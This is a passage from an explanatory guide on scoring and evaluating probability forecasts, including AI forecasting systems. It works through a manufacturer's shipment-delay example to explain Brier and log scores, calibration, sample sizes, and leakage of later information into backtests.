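The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores 0, one who gave it 70% scores −0.36, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6. The log score is also strictly proper. Metaculus bases its scores on it, and its *Scores FAQ* warns that a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. In machine learning, the log score with its sign reversed is called cross-entropy or log loss.

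The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one in 100 parts from a supplier has a dangerous defect, but a system puts the risk at one in 1,000. The system's expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of a forecaster who gives the right figure (0.00998 against 0.00990), but its expected log score is 25% worse (−0.070 against −0.056). *The problem with the Brier score*, a critique addressed to meteorologists, objects that the Brier score penalizes near-zero forecasts of rare events too lightly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones, as insurers and brake manufacturers do.

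Because the log score is so harsh, though, a single typing error or one outcome the warehouse recorded wrongly can ruin an otherwise excellent score. The same mistake worsens the average Brier score by at most 1 divided by the number of forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Ordinary late shipments are such a case, because most shipments have a 5% to 95% chance of being late, the logs contain mistakes, and no single late arrival is a catastrophe.

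MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and it switched from the Brier score to the log score after 2014. Under the log score, some players who had fallen behind gave one result a probability of 100% near the end of a tournament, and finished on minus infinity when it didn't happen.

To avoid infinite log scores, evaluators sometimes put a floor under the score, for example at −6.9, the score for giving 0.1% to what happened. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, proves that this makes the score improper. With that floor, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.2% chance expects −0.0138 from saying 0% and −0.0144 from saying 0.2%. It is safer to limit the forecasts instead, by treating any below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. Saying 0% then scores the same as saying 0.1%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic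 Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this with limits of one in a million, which matters because AI agents' stated confidence can cluster near 0% and 100%.

A buyer's choice of score could affect what sellers build. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained AI forecasters using five proper scoring rules as the reward. In theory, all five give the same incentive to be truthful, but the resulting systems behaved differently. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and the best ranking of likely events above unlikely ones, while training on the log score gave the best log score and the lowest calibration error. The systems differed less in overall accuracy than in calibration.

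### Two perfectly calibrated forecasters

Thirty of the manufacturer's 100 shipments are late. Forecaster A says 30% every time. Forecaster B says 10% for 60 shipments, of which 6 are late, and 60% for the other 40, of which 24 are late. Their Brier scores are:

- A: 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = **0.21**
- B, on the 60 shipments: 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09
- B, on the 40 shipments: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24
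- B overall: 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = **0.15**

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help the manufacturer decide which shipments to protect. At the earlier costs of $5,000 per late shipment and $2,000 per backup order, a backup is worth buying when the risk exceeds 40%. With A's forecasts, the manufacturer never buys a backup and loses $150,000. With B's, it spends $80,000 on 40 backups and loses $30,000 on six late shipments without backups, for a total of $110,000.

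In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that reveal the difference. The derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out step by step, uses the same algebra as the argument for honesty. Put together all the forecasts with the same stated probability *p*, and let *q* now be the frequency with which those events happened. The average score of the group is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging over all groups and rearranging gives

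Brier score = average of (*p* − *q*)² − average of (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the base rate and each group counts in proportion to its size. In words, the score is miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty that comes with the base rate. (Many papers call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".)

Both forecasters have a base-rate uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and no miscalibration. A also has no discrimination, so it scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Perfect calibration alone therefore scores no better than always forecasting the base rate. B's discrimination is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06, so it scores 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15.

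The total can hide part of how a forecaster performed. For example, a third forecaster, C, divides the shipments into the same groups as B, but says 30% where B says 10% and 90% where B says 60%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | Cost to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $150,000 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | $110,000 |
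| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $110,000 |

C ties with A on the Brier score but saves as much money as B, because its exaggerated numbers fall on the same side of 40% as B's accurate ones. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" only if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration, and C narrowly fails that test. The test is sensible for a buyer who doesn't know how readers will use the forecasts. A buyer with one decision and one threshold should also calculate the cost in money.

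In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets miscalibration as how much the score would improve if the buyer replaced each stated probability with the observed frequency, and discrimination as how much the corrected forecasts would then beat the base rate. Correcting C's 30% to 10% and its 90% to 60% would lower its Brier score to 0.15. The manufacturer should test the correction on new shipments, because a correction always looks good on the data that produced it.

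A forecaster can score high on discrimination even when its forecasts point the wrong way. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster who says 0% before every event that happens and 100% before every one that doesn't. This forecaster gets the highest possible discrimination, 0.21 on these shipments, but also a miscalibration of 1 and a Brier score of 1. Its forecasts would be very useful to anyone who noticed the pattern and reversed them.

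In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked several models about resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search for information. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus scored 0.193, which is 0.012 for miscalibration, minus 0.034 for discrimination, plus 0.215. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181. A seller could truthfully have advertised the model's good calibration, but its main weakness was in telling likely events from unlikely ones, which mattered more.

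The log score also puts B ahead of A, at −0.46 against −0.61. MacKay explains that if a bookmaker offered odds based on A's forecasts, and a gambler with B's forecasts staked the best fraction of his money each time, his money would grow at a rate equal to the difference in log score. Here that rate is 0.147 per shipment, or about 16%.

### Skill, compared with what?

B's 0.15 says little by itself, because repeating a low base rate also earns a low score. A skill score therefore compares a forecaster with a named reference:

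skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score).

With the base rate as the reference, B's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 29%. This means B's score is 29% of the way from the score for always forecasting the base rate to a perfect score. A skill of zero means the forecaster matched the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse.

The same forecasts can have very different skill. The last two references below have assumed scores.

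| Reference | Reference's Brier score | B's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 40% |
| Last year's late rate, if it was 20% | 0.22 | 32% |
| This year's late rate, 30% | 0.21 | 29% |
| The dispatcher's own estimates | 0.16 | 6% |
| A rival AI system | 0.14 | −7% |

A seller who advertises "40% better" without naming the comparison has probably chosen the one in the top row. Even the 29% needs scrutiny, because nobody knew this year's late rate when the year began. Brier made the same point about rain, arguing that a forecaster who can't tell one day from another still deserves credit for recognising that the whole period will be wetter than usual.

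Siegert thinks the reference should be the forecast people would use if they didn't have the system, including any trend or seasonal pattern that is easy to see. He thinks the long-run average is often a poor choice. He tests this on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score related to the Brier score but meant for quantities. The forecasts had an error of 0.138, against 0.215 for the historical average and 0.179 for a simple rule based on the previous summer. Their skill is therefore about 36% against the average, which didn't account for summers getting warmer, and 23% against the simple rule.

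The manufacturer's fallback is whatever the dispatcher does now. A system with 6% skill against the dispatcher may still be worth buying if it is cheap, but the manufacturer should know that the improvement is only 6%.

A system that scores worse than the reference can still be worth having. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four fairly small language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. But combining the models with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, gave a result 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone, because the models' errors differed from those in the existing forecasts. A buyer with a competent dispatcher should therefore score the dispatcher and the system both separately and together.

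Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. Skill scores don't completely fix this, and MacKay sees no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events with different base rates. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, though with the Brier score, forecasters gain less from hedging as the number of forecasts grows. A buyer who pays by results can avoid this impropriety by paying on the plain difference between the forecaster's score and the reference's, provided the forecaster can't influence the reference.

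### Calibration error depends on the bins

Many papers on AI report an "expected calibration error". To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice. A and B both have an error of zero. C's is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 percentage points.

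Calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, so it can't separate A from B. Peng and colleagues therefore caution that a lower calibration error doesn't imply a lower Brier score.

A calibration error computed from bins can also miss bad calibration. Suppose a system gives 50 shipments a 62% chance of being late and another 50 a 68% chance. In the first group 40 shipments (80%) are late, and in the second 25 (50%) are. If one bin covers 60% to 70%, it holds all 100 shipments. The average forecast in that bin is 65%, and 65 of the 100 shipments are late, so the calibration error is zero. With bins five points wide, the two groups fall in separate bins. The late rate is 18 points above the forecast in one and 18 points below it in the other, so the calibration error is 18 points.

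Narrow bins can make a system look worse calibrated than it is, because when a bin holds few forecasts, chance alone produces gaps between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a perfectly calibrated system makes 100 forecasts, ten in each of ten bins, its calibration error will average about 10 points. With 10,000 forecasts spread evenly over the same bins, it will average about 1 point. A seller whose system is tested on 10,000 questions will therefore look better calibrated than a seller whose equally good system is tested on 100.

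Murphy's decomposition has the same problem. If a system gives every shipment a slightly different probability, such as 31.2% and 31.3%, each forecast forms its own group, and the "frequency" in each group is either 0% or 100%. The system then appears to have perfect discrimination, and its entire Brier score counts as miscalibration. Binning the forecasts fixes this, but Siegert notes that the parts then no longer add up exactly to the original score. The Brier score itself needs no bins, but a buyer who uses them should fix them before seeing any outcomes and publish how many forecasts each one contains.

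### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system has made 100 forecasts of 70%. The number of those events that happen will still vary by luck. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed frequency and the true one:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

About 95% of the time, the frequency will be within two standard errors, so anything from 61 to 79 events out of 100 would be unremarkable. A buyer would have grounds for complaint at 50 events, but not at 64. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts, here 400 at the same probability level. A system that spreads its forecasts evenly across ten levels from 5% to 95% needs to make 1,000 before each level has 100.

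**Rare events.** A system says that each shipment has a 1% chance of being lost altogether, and the buyer wants to know whether the true risk might be 2%, which would double the insurance bill. A test normally allows a 5% chance of accusing a correct system and aims for "80% power", meaning an 80% chance of catching one that is wrong. Statistical tables turn those choices into multipliers of 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of cases needed is roughly

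(1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 980.

So the buyer needs about 1,000 resolved cases. It would then expect 10 losses if the system is right and 20 if the true risk is 2%. With only 100 cases, a shipper whose true risk is 2% has a 13% chance of seeing no losses.

**Comparing two systems.** One system scores 0.150 and another 0.167 on the same questions. To find out whether the gap of 0.017 is more than luck, the buyer subtracts one system's squared error from the other's on each question and looks at how much these differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.15, which is an assumption, the number of questions needed for the same 5% test and 80% power is

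(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.017² ≈ 610.

The assumption looks reasonable for AI systems. Li and colleagues publish intervals for five comparisons between models, each on over 1,100 questions, which imply standard deviations between about 0.13 and 0.21. The buyer would need about 460 questions at 0.13 and about 1,200 at 0.21. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. For a gap of 0.005, less than a third as large as the buyer's, the number is about 7,000.

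Comparing two systems takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Similar systems tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on questions that resolved after training. At that correlation, a buyer who gave each system separate questions would need four times as many per system for the same precision.

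MacKay has a shortcut that doesn't require any outcomes. If the root-mean-square difference between two forecasters' probabilities is *d*, the standard error of the gap between their Brier scores over *N* questions is at most about *d*/√*N*. For forecasters who differ by 10 percentage points on 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so their scores would need to differ by at least 0.02 before the buyer could be fairly confident that one is better. The manufacturer can run this calculation on the day it collects the forecasts and decide whether waiting for the outcomes is worthwhile.

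A and B differ by about 24 points, which makes them much easier to tell apart. Over 100 shipments, the gap between their scores is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.02. The manufacturer can therefore be fairly sure that B is better, but not by how much. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10.

A worse forecaster can stay ahead by luck for longer than most people expect. MacKay imagines a series of events that each have exactly a 50% chance, one forecaster who knows this, and another who is always ten points off. The first scores 0.25 every time. If the second says 60%, for example, the score is either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26. After 100 questions the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400 about 2%. In 2010 MacKay won his department's 64-match World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been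 lucky.

These calculations also assume that the buyer picks the number of questions in advance and checks the results only once. If a manager instead runs a 5% test after every 200 shipments and stops at the first "significant" difference, the chance of a false alarm within five checks is about 14%. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) replaces the usual test with an e-value, which lets the buyer keep checking as outcomes arrive and stop at any time. It is simpler to fix the date of the comparison beforehand.

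### Shipments that are late together

The formulas above treat every forecast as separate evidence, but the outcomes of several forecasts can depend on the same event. Ten shipments on one container ship, for example, will all be late if the ship is late. If a system gave each shipment a 10% chance of being late and a storm delays the ship, the log will contain ten forecasts that look bad because of one storm.

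Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect". Suppose the manufacturer has 500 forecasts in groups of 10, and the correlation between the errors within a group is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In each group, every forecast shares some of its luck with the nine others, which increases the variance of the average by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

The 500 forecasts then carry as much information as 500/3.7, or about 135, independent ones. For events with a 30% chance, the standard error rises from 2.0 points to 3.9. Comparing two systems takes about 2,260 questions instead of 610, if the differences between their errors are correlated to the same degree.

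Adding more shipments to the same groups hardly helps. A group of 10 is worth 2.7 independent forecasts, and a group of 1,000 is worth only 3.3. If everything the manufacturer imports arrives on ten ships, even thousands of logged shipments are worth no more than about 33 independent forecasts. To get more evidence, the manufacturer needs to log shipments from more ships or over more months.

The correlation is seldom known beforehand. A buyer can avoid guessing it by averaging the scores within each ship or week and treating each average as one observation, so that 500 shipments in 50 groups count as 50 observations. The averages will still be correlated if a port strike affects many ships at once, in which case the port or the month would be a better group.

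Public question sets have the same problem to varying degrees. Tiwari and colleagues grouped their 4,974 questions by shared event or series and got 4,119 clusters, an average of only 1.2 questions each. Five hundred questions about one election would be much less informative, because a single surprising result could decide most of them.

### Which buyers reach these numbers

The table below shows how many forecasts a buyer needs for three kinds of check. With 100 independent forecasts, a buyer can tell whether a system's average forecast is right to within about 10 points. With 610, the buyer can distinguish two systems whose Brier scores differ by 0.017. With 1,000 forecasts of a 1% risk, the buyer can tell whether the risk is really 2%. The time needed to reach these numbers is counted from when outcomes begin to arrive.

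The payment company, the individual and the merging company are hypothetical, and the manufacturer's figures assume groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3. The other two rows use real volumes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluator that had AI systems write and resolve 1,499 questions, although a human check of 100 suggested that about 4% should have been thrown out. The tournament is the second year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study funded by the US intelligence community. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that its 44 superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in the first year, forecast 123 events, of which 23 happened. The sample is still 123 events, however many people forecast each one, because their forecasts share the same outcomes.

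The table uses "never" for anything that would take several years. The tournament would need five years to reach 610 questions. AI companies now replace their models within months, so no one would still be selling the tested system by then.

| Buyer or evaluator | Forecasts | 100: average roughly right? | 610: which of two close systems? | 1,000: is a 1% risk really 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company checking for fraud | 100,000 a month | Within a month | Within a month | Within a month |
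| Manufacturer | 5,200 a year, worth about 1,400 | Within a month | Within a year | Within a year, if it asks about a 1% risk for every shipment |
| Evaluator with automated questions | 1,499 in one batch | When the batch resolves | When the batch resolves, if few questions share a cause | Never, unless it writes questions about rare events |
| Forecasting tournament | 123 a year | Within a year | Never | Never |
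| Individual who logs three forecasts a week | About 150 a year | Within a year | Never | Never |
| Company considering mergers | 2 a year | Never | Never | Never |

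## Getting a verdict before the outcomes arrive

A manufacturer choosing an AI system this month can't wait a year for 5,200 shipments to arrive, and by then the seller will probably have replaced the system. If similar events have already happened, the manufacturer can run a backtest, in which the system "forecasts" past events as if from an earlier date. Forecasts about 2040 are harder to check, because nobody has 14 years of outcomes from today's systems, so an evaluator can only look for signs of error in the forecasts themselves.

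### How later information gets into a backtest

Suppose the manufacturer picks 1,000 of last year's shipments and asks a system how likely each one was to be late, using only information available on the day of the order. The manufacturer can calculate a Brier score the same afternoon, but the score is only meaningful if the system has no information from after the order date. Later information can reach the system through the questions, search results or its training, a problem evaluators call leakage.

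**Questions.** A question's presence in a set of resolved questions can reveal its answer, as it did for the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. Paleka and colleagues also cite a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes.

At least 10% of the questions in one published set had this flaw. If a system that would otherwise score 0.20 answers a tenth of the questions perfectly by this kind of deduction, its average falls to 0.18. That improvement of 0.02 is larger than the 0.017 gap that took about 610 questions to detect.

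Questions that AI systems write from later news reports contain subtler clues to their answers. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such set, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same method got 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The small model presumably learned what sort of event gets into the news, since it had no information about the events themselves.

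**Search results.** Most AI forecasters search the web, so evaluators often set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had a page that directly gave the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

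Some of the pages had changed since publication. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information itself, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A missing event can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one by 2024.

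To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer. An AI model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. Those 93 questions are the worst cases, so leaks would improve scores less in an ordinary backtest. The same model made the forecasts and judged which pages leaked, so it might misread a page the same way both times. It gave the same severity grade as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

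Present-day search ranking is harder to fix than wrong dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about US politics, though the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 Capitol attack. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 showed the city's Institute of Virology prominently. Each page may be old, but the ranking reflects what later became important. A forecaster who saw those results in 2018 would have had good reason to wonder about the institute.

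Filtering search results by date reduces leaks of later information but doesn't eliminate them. In *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark that uses such a filter, 137 of 10,000 results that passed it still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If these results were spread at random, a system that read 50 results for a question would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one, though many of those facts would be irrelevant to the question.

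A language model also retains information from its training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which that data is supposed to end, to warn users about stale answers, but they don't guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date of Joe Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, and it could not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Developers sometimes also add recent facts to the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation.

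Telling a model to forget what it learned about events after a cutoff date doesn't work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't identify which of their beliefs date from after the cutoff. It proposes a separate program that checks each claim in a forecast's reasoning against dated evidence and makes the model start again when a claim is too recent.

The safest rule for a backtest is to use only events from after the model's release, since its training must have ended by then. Paleka and colleagues suggest either this or a buffer of a few months after the stated training cutoff. Both rules leave a short test period, because developers now release models soon after the cutoff and replace them quickly. That period provides few questions, and they are mostly short-range. If developers begin updating models continuously, backtests may become impossible.

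The manufacturer has an advantage over a public evaluator because its warehouse log isn't on the web. No model can have memorised that shipment 47 was late, although a model may remember the port strike that delayed it. The greater danger is the company's own database, where old records will contain the answer if staff overwrite the "expected arrival" field whenever a carrier reports a delay. Financial data has the same problem. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. The manufacturer should therefore run its backtest on a database backup from the forecast date.

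### Separating leakage from recent knowledge

A common check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator suspects leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that such a gap is not reliable evidence of leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an outcome. Then they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, and would have failed the check.

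Those models had an innocent reason to do better on the earlier questions. A model whose training ended in August knows the state of the world in August. It can forecast September better than the following March, just as a person back from a long expedition would be worse at predicting next week's news. Zhang and Stadie call this recency. Since recency and leakage both depend on the same cutoff, they can produce identical scores, as these invented models show:

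| Model | Score before the cutoff, using legitimate knowledge | Improvement from leakage | Measured score before | Measured score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with fresher knowledge of earlier events | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Leaky, with no such advantage | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Clean, with equally hard questions throughout | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leaky, with harder questions before the cutoff | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

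An evaluator sees only the last two columns. The first two models look alike there, and so do the last two, so even equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions can't resolve this ambiguity. If a model scores 0.15 before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and the data alone can't narrow that range.

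A little leakage also has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that a model would honestly give probability *h*, that the outcome is *y* (1 or 0), and that leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The forecast becomes

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

Its distance from the outcome shrinks to (1 − *w*) times what it was, so its squared error shrinks to (1 − *w*)² times what it was. The improvement is therefore

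(*h* − *y*)² × (1 − (1 − *w*)²) = (*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*).

With half the leaked signal, *w* = 0.5 and *w*(2 − *w*) = 0.75, so the model already gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. For example, a model that would give shipment 47 a 30% chance of being late without the leak scores 0.49 if it is late. A vague memory of trouble at the port moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, and the score falls to about 0.12. Complete knowledge would lower it only the rest of the way to zero.

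The formula also implies that leakage helps most on surprising outcomes. If the model would have assigned 90% to the actual outcome without the leak, leakage can improve its score by at most 0.01. An evaluator should therefore suspect memory most on the questions where a backtest seems to show unusual foresight.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by creating leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of a Qwen model, an open model from Alibaba, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text. One copy's text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, while the other's included the same documents without the outcomes. Both copies gained the same recent knowledge, but only the first could have memorised answers. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64, the gain was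 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted a larger gain.

Measuring leakage in a real model requires a comparison, and one option is to compare its scores on events just before and just after a known cutoff. A sudden worsening after the cutoff is a sign of leakage, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. In the experiment, the leaky copy showed a jump of 0.052 and the clean one a jump of 0.012. The leaky copy's jump was about twice the true average benefit of 0.024, because most of the planted outcomes were "no" and the copy had learned to lean towards "no" everywhere, which hurt its score after the cutoff. A jump is therefore better for detecting leakage than for estimating its size.

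The other option is a matched clean model, whose training data can't include any of the outcomes but which loses accuracy with time in the same way. Suppose the suspect model's score worsens by 0.05, from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it. On the same questions, the clean model's score worsens by 0.03, from 0.19 to 0.22. If recency explains 0.03, leakage explains the remaining 0.02, and the suspect model's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.17. The clean model doesn't have to be as good as the suspect model, but it must be good enough to benefit from recent knowledge. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model for one comparison, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no statistically significant leakage.

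They then applied these methods to leading models and found one clear jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. The jump rests on only 60 questions from before that date, and a comparison with different models gave a smaller, insignificant figure. They present it as a sign of contamination, not as an accusation. For the other models, the tests would typically have missed any leakage smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. That is at least three times the 0.017 gap between the two systems the manufacturer wanted to compare, so a backtest can pass these tests and still rank the wrong system first.

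### Building a dated test environment

An evaluator can prevent much of the leakage through search by controlling what the system reads. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a test environment that recreates what a forecaster could have looked up on a chosen date. Its first release has 287 questions in nine fields, all posed as of 1 July 2026.

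The builders wanted questions that someone could have asked on that date. An AI agent searched calendars and news published before then for events that were still pending, such as company results, central bank decisions and film openings. The builders used fixed rules to set the thresholds. For example, one question was whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A second agent checked the wording. The builders also took 33 questions from Polymarket.

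They then built an archive of 20.1 million news pages that a web crawler had saved before 1 July, along with the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. A page that the crawler saved in June can't contain news from August. The search tool also ranks pages using only the text in the archive, which avoids the problem with "wuhan".

An archive misses many company and government pages, so the environment adds a live web search and checks every page. An AI reviewer removes menus and recommended articles, then judges whether the rest was public before the cutoff. If any of the remaining text is too recent or its timing is unclear, the reviewer withholds the whole page. The reviewer isn't given the question or the answer. Wang and colleagues criticise another environment, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter is given the answer. That filter once withheld a legitimate award forecast,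 published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. Filtering this way can remove accurate forecasts while leaving inaccurate ones available.

The reviewer withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through. Reviewing pages for all the runs cost about $1,200, which a large buyer could easily afford.

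All eight AI models that could search did better with search than without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, improved from a Brier score of about 0.21 to 0.17. On average, the archive alone provided about four fifths of the gain, so leaked web pages can't explain most of it. But 62% of the questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 62% every time would have scored 0.24, and GPT-6 Astra's score was only about 27% better than that. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six models scored slightly above or below the market, but that is far too few questions to rank them.

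FABench can't remove what the models learned in training. Seven of the eight were released after 1 July, so they fail the strict rule about release dates, and most of their developers don't state a cutoff. Wang and colleagues reply that no model did well enough without search to suggest that it knew the outcomes. That rules out wholesale memorising but not partial knowledge, and half a signal gives 75% of the benefit. The most accurate model without search, Claude Opus 5.5, also had the latest stated cutoff, in June. It may have been more skilled, better informed or slightly contaminated. Some of the first release's questions also came from agents that could see the outcomes. A buyer could use such a test to eliminate weak systems in an afternoon and start a live record for the rest the same day.

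### Probabilities that contradict each other

A backtest of 14-year forecasts would need a model trained on nothing written since 2012, and no such model resembles the ones sold today. So an evaluator has to judge a forecast of whether colds in the United States will halve by 2040 without relying on outcomes.

An evaluator can ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a system gives a 7% chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, and elsewhere a 9% chance that it will halve by 2035. Anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The evaluator can therefore tell today that the two forecasts are wrong by at least two percentage points in total.

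Other checks use more of the laws of probability. The chances of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%. Conditional forecasts must also fit the overall forecast. Suppose the system gives a 20% chance that an effective nasal spray reaches the market, a 50% chance that colds are halved if the spray does reach the market, and a 2% chance that they are halved if it doesn't. The overall chance that colds are halved must then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%, so the system is inconsistent if it answers 7% when asked for that chance directly.

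People are especially likely to make mistakes about risks that build up over time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which amounts to 63.4% over a century if each year is independent. Adding the yearly risks wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%. The manufacturer can apply the same check to forecasts about suppliers. If a system gives a supplier a 5% chance of failing in each year that it is still in business, its ten-year figure should be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the system gives 15% instead, at least one of its two figures is wrong.

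Consistency checks catch careless reasoning, and evaluators can run thousands of them without waiting for outcomes, but they miss a mistake that affects all the answers in the same way. A system passes if it gives a 50% chance that colds will halve by 2035 and a 70% chance that they will by 2040, but it would also pass with 0.5% and 0.7%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that two errors can cancel. A forecaster who sets the risk too high for the first five years, then raises it too little for 25 years, may end up closer to the truth than one who makes only the first error.

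### Scoring forecasters against one another

An organiser can also score and pay forecasters before the outcome is known by comparing their forecasts with each other's. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. Suppose the second group's median for the cold question is 7%. A member of the first group who predicted 8% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who predicted 30% has an error of 0.0529.

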